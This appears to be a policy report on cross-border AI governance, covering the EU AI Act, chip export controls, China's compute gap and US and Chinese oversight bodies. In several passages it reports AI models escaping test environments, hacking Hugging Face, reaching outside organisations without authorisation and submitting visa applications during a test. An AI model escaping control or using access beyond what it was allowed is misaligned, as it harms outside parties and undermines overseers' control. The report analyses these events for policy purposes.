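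The best measurements of a law's effects abroad come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU began to enforce in 2018. Large companies would rather follow one set of rules everywhere than several, which Columbia Business School gives as the usual explanation for the law's influence. Christian Peukert and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), which followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. The sites shared less data with outside technology companies, including sites the law did not cover. But Google lost less business than its rivals, so its market share grew.

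*The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* (2022), by Jens Frankenreiter, gives less reason for optimism. It compared companies' privacy policies and found that many American services gave Europeans rights that they did not give to Americans. The two results are compatible. A website owner may remove a tracking tool for everyone because that is simpler, while a company with lawyers can easily write two policies. Frontier developers also have plenty of lawyers, and they will make separate versions wherever the technology allows it.

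Governments have copied some of the rules too. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sorts AI by risk as the EU's does, but its largest fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. The final text of New York's AI law closely follows California's. But a copied law may have little effect. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that more than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 law on defective products, which had led to little litigation even in Europe.

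### Accidents before release

The first serious test of the AI Act came from incidents inside AI laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That summer an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered model theft, access for outside testers and how developers monitor the use of their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies then, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer had to answer. In October, Bot Mutiny's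 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had received requests about the summer's incidents because the AI Office considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

The Act gives the EU influence over development elsewhere, because a European official can ask a company in San Francisco how it guards a model, and the company can be fined if it refuses to answer. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts a model that its developer uses only internally, if that use is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI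 did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is also vague about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

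Under the code of practice, which goes further than the Act, signatories should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in models that only their own staff use. These provisions matter because a laboratory may use its strongest model to speed up its research for months before releasing it to customers.

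The EU's AI Act has even less influence over American and Chinese military systems. It excludes AI that governments use only for defence or national security, and a secret state project with no customers would have no European sales to lose.

A company could also relocate, but a laboratory that leaves Europe is still subject to the AI Act if it wants European customers. Leaving California might weaken the state's power over a developer, but staff, investors and data centres are hard to move. Relocation would become a more serious threat if Europe or California demanded much more than reports and tests.

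### Models that cross borders without a sale

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began in April and drew on company documents, written answers and classified briefings.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry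 Deepens* reports that Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor, from Moonshot's Kimi.

Airbnb and DoorDash downloaded Chinese models without contracting with the developers or paying them. A law like the AI Act normally works by threatening a seller with fines or exclusion from the market, but here there was no sale to block and no revenue to fine. For the same reason, sales figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

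The models still reflect choices their developers made under another country's rules, including what training data to use, which topics to avoid and how much safety testing to do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that users can adapt and rename a model and put it in other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it much harder to trace than telecoms equipment. It estimates that removing the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. If so, a rule in Beijing or Brussels requiring those safeguards would have little effect on a determined attacker.

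The chairmen want the government to support American open-weight models, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes their description of the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Three examples chosen by investigators cannot show how common the practice is. The chairmen do not appear to accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, and they accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a state newspaper's account of the inquiry, quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

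A government can still regulate the companies that use a foreign model. CDO Magazine notes that several American agencies restrict Chinese AI services, although private companies may use them. Congress could extend such limits to banks or power companies, whose offices inspectors can visit. This would protect their services from a bad model, but it would not stop the model's developer from training a stronger one, and criminals would ignore it.

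### Products and development

A jurisdiction's product laws can clearly have effects abroad, especially when a company wants to sell there, cannot hide its product and would find it expensive to make two versions. The GDPR evidence suggests that companies will make some changes worldwide and others only within the jurisdiction. For frontier AI, security measures and internal responsibilities are most likely to spread, and these matter more for extreme risks than chatbot labels do.

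The evidence that these laws change how AI is developed is much weaker. The EU's AI Office can question American laboratories about how they test and secure their models, and California can ask developers about models they never release. Neither has yet been shown to make a developer train a smaller model or delay or stop a training run. There is even less evidence of influence over Chinese developers, who have not joined the EU's codes and can reach foreign users by publishing model weights.

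A much tougher European law might not change this. Suppose the EU let AI companies sell there only if they paused frontier training. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would weigh that loss against what it expected to gain from reaching superintelligence first, and it would give up Europe if it believed the first developer would dominate the world economy. If only the more cautious American companies obeyed, the result could resemble the one-sided slowdowns in Gan's model, some of which made a catastrophe more likely.

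The governments that could stop a training run are those of the countries that host the laboratories and data centres. Fable 5 was briefly unavailable worldwide because the American government gave an order to an American company. A government that wants to slow development in another country can do so more directly by withholding something the developers cannot easily replace, such as advanced chips, than by regulating what they sell.

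## What chip export controls have done

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a government with influence over those companies can keep the chips from a rival. Nvidia designs most of the world's supply in California but owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. The chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies and an American one. To make chips as good as Nvidia's, China would have to replace all of these suppliers.

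### How American rules apply abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists goods that nobody may export to certain countries without a licence. The *foreign direct product rule* extends American licensing to foreign goods made with American technology, software or machines. TSMC uses all three, so the rule covers a chip that it makes in Taiwan and sells to a Chinese customer, which an ordinary export rule would not. If TSMC defied the US government, it could lose the machines, spare parts and design software that keep its factories running, and it has no other source for much of this equipment. By contrast, a developer that dislikes European AI rules can avoid them by giving up its European customers.

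Allies also have to cooperate. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted some older equipment as well, both after American pressure.

### From the first rules to rented computing

The first broad controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that could both calculate very fast and exchange data very fast with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and legally sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, in China until BIS changed the criteria a year later.

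| Date | Decision in Washington | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and for advanced chip-making equipment | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800 |
| **October 2023** | New definition based on calculating power | Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 for China |
| **December 2024** | Licences for high-bandwidth memory | Huawei uses foreign memory it bought earlier |
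| **January 2025** | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips | The Trump administration drops it in May without ever enforcing it |
| **April 2025** | Licences for the H20 | Washington allows sales again in July, but Beijing discourages purchases |
| **December 2025** | President Trump agrees to H200 sales | Only a very small number reach China by July 2026 |
| **November 2026** | Licences for chips abroad that Chinese companies rent in large numbers | Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence |

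The H200 matches the H100 in computing speed and is more than six times as fast as the H20. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026) reports the unusual condition that the American government takes a share of the revenue.

The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closes a gap that since 2022 had let Chinese companies use foreign data centres to rent chips they could not import. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter files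 reports.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or a group of linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would take about two years to repeat GPT-4's training run. A Chinese company could not train a frontier model within the limit, but it could run a great many small experiments, and Scher found that new techniques often begin in such experiments.

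The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos. BIS considers these harmless, but the same chips could train a language model at night. Checking that they don't would require monitoring declared chips, and engineers are still developing the methods to do that.

### Measuring the gap in compute

China's largest AI data centres are far smaller than America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia by measuring its rooftop cooling units in satellite images. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling shows roughly how much power the buildings can use. They excluded one part of the campus because it had too little cooling for modern AI chips. They estimated that the four remaining buildings could supply 286 megawatts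 to servers. Three of the four appeared to be running, based partly on moving fans and water vapour in the images.

Because the images could not show which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C performs like 0.76 of an H100, which puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of 3% to 12%. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower the figure to about 5.5%. Two other Chinese sites may be as large as Horinger or slightly larger.

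The size of the largest site matters most for a single huge training run. China's chip output is a better measure of its capacity for other AI work, and the gap in output is wider. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them.

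Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, because Huawei cannot get the machines for the newest manufacturing processes. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. That implies about 1% without smuggling, a lower percentage than today. Huawei's current output probably overstates what it can sustain, because much of the memory comes from stocks it built up before the restrictions.

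The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* overstates how far Huawei trails Nvidia. It says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to about four times Nvidia's present output.

The national totals cited earlier show a smaller gap, with America at about seven times China's compute. Much of the difference probably comes from foreign chips that China bought legally or smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most were H100s, 140,000 chips would have about 1.7 times the capacity of Horinger. The range is so wide because the estimate relied largely on press reports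 of particular deals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like the checks banks run on their customers, because it cannot otherwise know how China uses its compute or evades the controls.

### Why China bought so few H200s

In July 2026, seven months after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, China approved H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence probably covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

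Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in one quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Assuming a price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or roughly enough for another Horinger. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing deal, and Nvidia left Chinese data centres out of its next sales forecast.

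These orders are low compared with the three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations feared, which would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But low orders don't show that Chinese companies have enough chips, because Beijing decided case by case who could import. The figures reflect its wish to protect Huawei's market as well as what companies wanted to buy. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

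### How Chinese companies adapted

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, and DeepSeek made up for the H800's slow connections by scheduling the work so that chips kept calculating while they waited for data. Nvidia had been free to sell H800s in China until late 2023, which undercuts some commentators' claim that V3 proved the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek also published many of its efficient methods, which help companies with more chips too.

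Companies can reduce the research and computing they need by training a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic supports chip controls and competes with all three companies. The number of exchanges also does not show how much they learned from Claude. Still, chip controls do not stop this kind of copying, because it requires little more than an internet connection.

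Others took their data to chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 4.8 million gigabytes of training data, and had rented about 300 servers there. The November rule targets such arrangements, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

Finally, developers are learning to use Chinese chips. They started by running finished models on them, because that needs less communication between chips than training does. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's hardware, then gone back to Nvidia's. By December 2026, according to the news site TechNode, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips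 are also starting to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems.

Chinese AI chips still take developers extra effort to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. People in China's technology industry disagree about how much this matters. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). But in January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With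 US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering their expectations, and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

### Do the controls buy time?

The best argument for the controls is that they preserve a lead that American developers could use for safety work. There is good evidence that the controls limit China's compute, since Huawei is short of exactly the things they restrict. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what those models would be like without the controls. The average lag behind American models has changed little since 2023, which could mean that the controls stopped China from catching up, or that they made little difference because Chinese companies kept learning from American ones.

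Gan's model shows how a large gap in compute can exist alongside a small gap in capability. It assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so 14 times the compute makes research less than four times as fast, and copying helps the follower keep up. Further restrictions have little effect in the model once takeoff has begun, but a gap built up over years has more. A follower with China's share of compute takes nearly twice as long to catch up in the model as one with as much compute as the leader. Not all of that difference is due to the controls, because American companies also spend far more on chips. The extra months could also matter for diplomacy, since countries in a monitored joint pause would need time to respond to cheating.

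So far American companies have mostly used their advantage to build stronger models faster. The controls can create the time that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on alignment, but someone in the United States would still have to decide to use it that way.

### Do they speed up China's own chip industry?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued in 2025 that the controls had failed and had handed the Chinese market to local competitors. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, but his argument does not depend on that motive. Chinese companies that might have bought from Nvidia indefinitely now have to buy from Huawei and help it fix its software.

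China had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2014, when it set up a national investment fund for the industry. Selling it better chips doesn't seem to change that goal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that H200 sales help Chinese developers in the short term but have not altered the push for self-sufficiency, and Beijing's restrictions on imports support that view. The controls probably did make Chinese companies more willing to accept the self-sufficiency policy, which they might otherwise have resisted.

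This leaves Washington with an awkward choice about when to use its influence. Every year of controls keeps chips out of Chinese data centres, but also gives China a stronger reason to build a supply chain that no other government can interrupt. The concentration that makes the controls possible would also, as Ansari pointed out, be very useful for verifying an agreement, though it may not last long enough to be used for both.

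### Do they damage cooperation?

Beijing has treated the controls as hostile since they began. After the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, China publicly complained about American restrictions. China can also retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which magnets and many electronics need, and in 2025 it restricted their export. American officials linked the return of H20 sales that summer to a deal on rare earths, so a government considering export controls has to account for what it needs from the other country.

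Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe Trump's licensing policy as "more aggressive and transactional" than Biden's, and think other countries' ability to train their own frontier models may come to depend on the White House. Malaysia and Brazil have some reason to agree because of the November rule.

However, the controls have not made talks impossible. The two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in 2026 with the controls still in force, and Washington issued its rule on rented computing in the same month as the November summit. The controls may harm trust more than they hinder meetings, because Chinese officials who believe that the United States wants to keep their country behind will suspect that an American proposal to limit training runs has the same purpose.

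### Chips for safety

Some Chinese participants in discussions with Americans have sought a trade in which China would do more on AI safety and the United States would relax its chip controls. The trade appeals to China because chips are what its developers lack most. A concession on chips would also be some evidence that American safety proposals are not just another way to hold China back. From Beijing's point of view, a country that is behind makes a real sacrifice when it slows down to test its models, so it is reasonable to ask for something in return.

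American analysts generally reject trading chips for safety work. Sheehan worries that safety work done only for chips would be half-hearted. China could also stop its safety research the day after the chips arrived and keep using them for years, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that the research had stopped. Meanwhile, the extra compute would help China catch up. Rewarding safety work with chips could even lead China to withhold it until it was offered more.

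These are good reasons not to exchange a shipment of chips for a promise, but they are less convincing against a trade that Washington could reverse. Chips in Malaysia or Singapore can serve Chinese customers under a licence that BIS could withdraw, and BIS will consider applications under the new rule case by case. In principle, it could approve rentals only for developers that let outside experts test their models, and cut off those that stopped. China may well refuse to let its companies depend on such an arrangement. But the United States has little basis for objecting in principle to trading chips for something in return, since it has already agreed to sell H200s for a share of the revenue, without asking for any safety work.

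### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models, agents and computing clusters. Its commerce ministry said it wanted to stop technology from spreading improperly or getting out of control. The draft would ban exports of technology that lets AI generate and alter malicious code, and require licences to export technology that helps AI find security flaws. According to Global Times, it would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

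The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry also promised automatic licences for new open-source releases, for data centres that Chinese companies run abroad and for joint research with foreigners. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

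An attacker who wants a capable Chinese model could therefore still download one. But the registration requirement lets Beijing examine a model before it leaves the country, and Beijing could later use that review to hold back a dangerous one. AsiaOne reports that Chinese authorities had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would protect Chinese technology and, perhaps incidentally, slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

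### Slower does not mean safer

Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer has, but not how the developer uses it. A Chinese company that is short of chips has to divide them among training, customers and safety research, and if it fears falling further behind, it may cut safety research first. It could also do less testing before release. Slower development would make the company safer only if it used the extra time to be more careful, and the controls don't reward it for doing so.

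The controls do not have that purpose either. The November rule's examples of danger include weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, but not loss of control. A licence could in theory require safety tests, as Belfield's chip agreement would, but the American rules mostly concern who the customer is and how much computing power it gets.

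Chip export controls also leave American developers free to race. In Gan's main simulation of a race, most of the danger comes from the leader's own programme, so even a perfect blockade of the follower would not remove it.

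## National oversight bodies in the two countries

An agreement between rivals also requires each government to restrain its own developers. If the United States and China agreed that their companies would not build models above a certain level of capability, each government would need someone who could test the models, decide whether one exceeded that level and order its developer to stop.

Accidents create a similar need. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) that governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, calming the crisis would require a Chinese official who knew what had happened and had the authority to tell Washington. Neither a diplomat without engineers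 nor an engineer at the developer would meet both requirements.

Neither country has a body that can do all this, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where people who know how to test models usually have no authority over the models, and the agencies with authority usually lack the expertise.

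### Who tests American models

CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, has more experience with frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it test their models. It can recommend changes but cannot require them or block a release.

CAISI also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. CAISI later published a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it had conducted with its British counterpart, so the pause either was short or did not cover Chinese models.

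The security agencies have more influence but narrower expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, knows a great deal about hacking. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret facility since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and Anthropic also developed software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers. Their work combines secret knowledge with technical skill, but it covers only nuclear and radiological weapons.

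### The voluntary review

President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, and for more than a year afterward he mostly tried to remove obstacles to AI development.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security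 Executive Order* (2026).

The review has large gaps. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens or deceiving its operators would not qualify as a covered model. The 30-day period also comes just before release, too late to cover the developer's own earlier use of the model. The agencies that judge the danger also want to use the technology themselves. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that in the same week, Trump told them to adopt advanced AI faster and protect it from foreign theft.

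Officials showed the White House's finished framework for testing AI models to more than a dozen companies on 4 August. Gao Ya (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* ("White House Calls In AI Giants: Is the American Framework for Regulating Models Settled?"), reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models and that no single official was in charge. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce led the work together. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

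### Who can stop a release or a training run?

No American law gives an agency a general power to approve or block new models, and Trump's order explicitly does not create one. Even so, the government interfered with two companies' models within weeks of the order.

In June, a Commerce Department export directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. The Asia Society describes the directive as a ban on foreign nationals using the model, imposed because officials feared that foreign adversaries could get around its safeguards. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone. Gao reports that Anthropic also had to withdraw Mythos 5, another top model. At the end of June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request, to a few trusted partners, each approved by officials.

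Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that this amounts to "soft compliance". The programme is voluntary in name, but once the White House decides that a model threatens national security, its developer cannot realistically refuse. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and the basis for the action against Anthropic. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc".

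The June decisions show that Washington can stop a release quickly, but also why unwritten powers are a weak basis for an agreement. The administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic, so outsiders could not easily tell how much the decisions were motivated by safety, and a Chinese negotiator could not predict when Washington would stop another release.

Stopping a training run would be harder, because export law covers transfers to foreigners and offers no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model for its own use. A president might claim emergency powers and then have to defend that claim in court. For now, only a company's own leaders can clearly halt an American training run.

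### A pledge and a task force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, frontier developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and report the results to independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties.

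The pledge may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them.

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It therefore has access to the president that CAISI lacks, but none of its four leaders runs a body that specialises in testing frontier models.

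The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and that the Pentagon's technology chief will build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. Their first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

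Congress could give an agency clear power to act, but it has struggled to agree. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner each tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act failed (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*), and a Republican blocked Warner's AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*).

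American policy therefore depends heavily on the president, whose statements have varied. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him in early November saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Someone can consistently favour light voluntary rules and reject strict ones, but neither companies nor Beijing can tell much from these statements about what Washington would do if a test found a dangerous model.

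### Can companies slow down together?

If the government will not slow frontier development, companies might agree to do it themselves. Several of their leaders publicly supported a slowdown in September. But a joint slowdown is legally risky. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and companies that jointly delay products can look like a cartel limiting supply. Customers who prove they lost money can recover three times their losses.

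Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough.

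Amodei and Altman may both be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share methods for testing models or warn each other about attacks without a waiver, since this takes nothing away from customers. An agreement to delay stronger models is legally much riskier, even if the motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

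The signatories of the White House accord promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, but the accord does not remove this risk because a president's signature does not suspend antitrust law. The older Defense Production Act might help. It lets the government approve agreements between competitors for national defence and gives companies that follow them some protection from antitrust suits. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

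Companies also disagree about which rules they want. According to Gao, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants one national standard in place of separate state laws, and Google prefers voluntary audits that an independent body would check under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on models themselves. A waiver would let these companies talk but wouldn't make them agree, and if only some of them slowed down, the others could overtake them.

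### Registration and testing in China

China has compulsory rules, while the United States relies on cooperation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet, requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. The developer of the underlying model must carry out a security assessment. Other rules require labels on AI-generated content, and Caixin Global reports that China also has ethics reviews.

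The tests focus on a model's output. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers must find at least 90% of the model's answers acceptable in a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Such a test can catch a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party, but it is not designed to find out whether a model could escape its developer's control.

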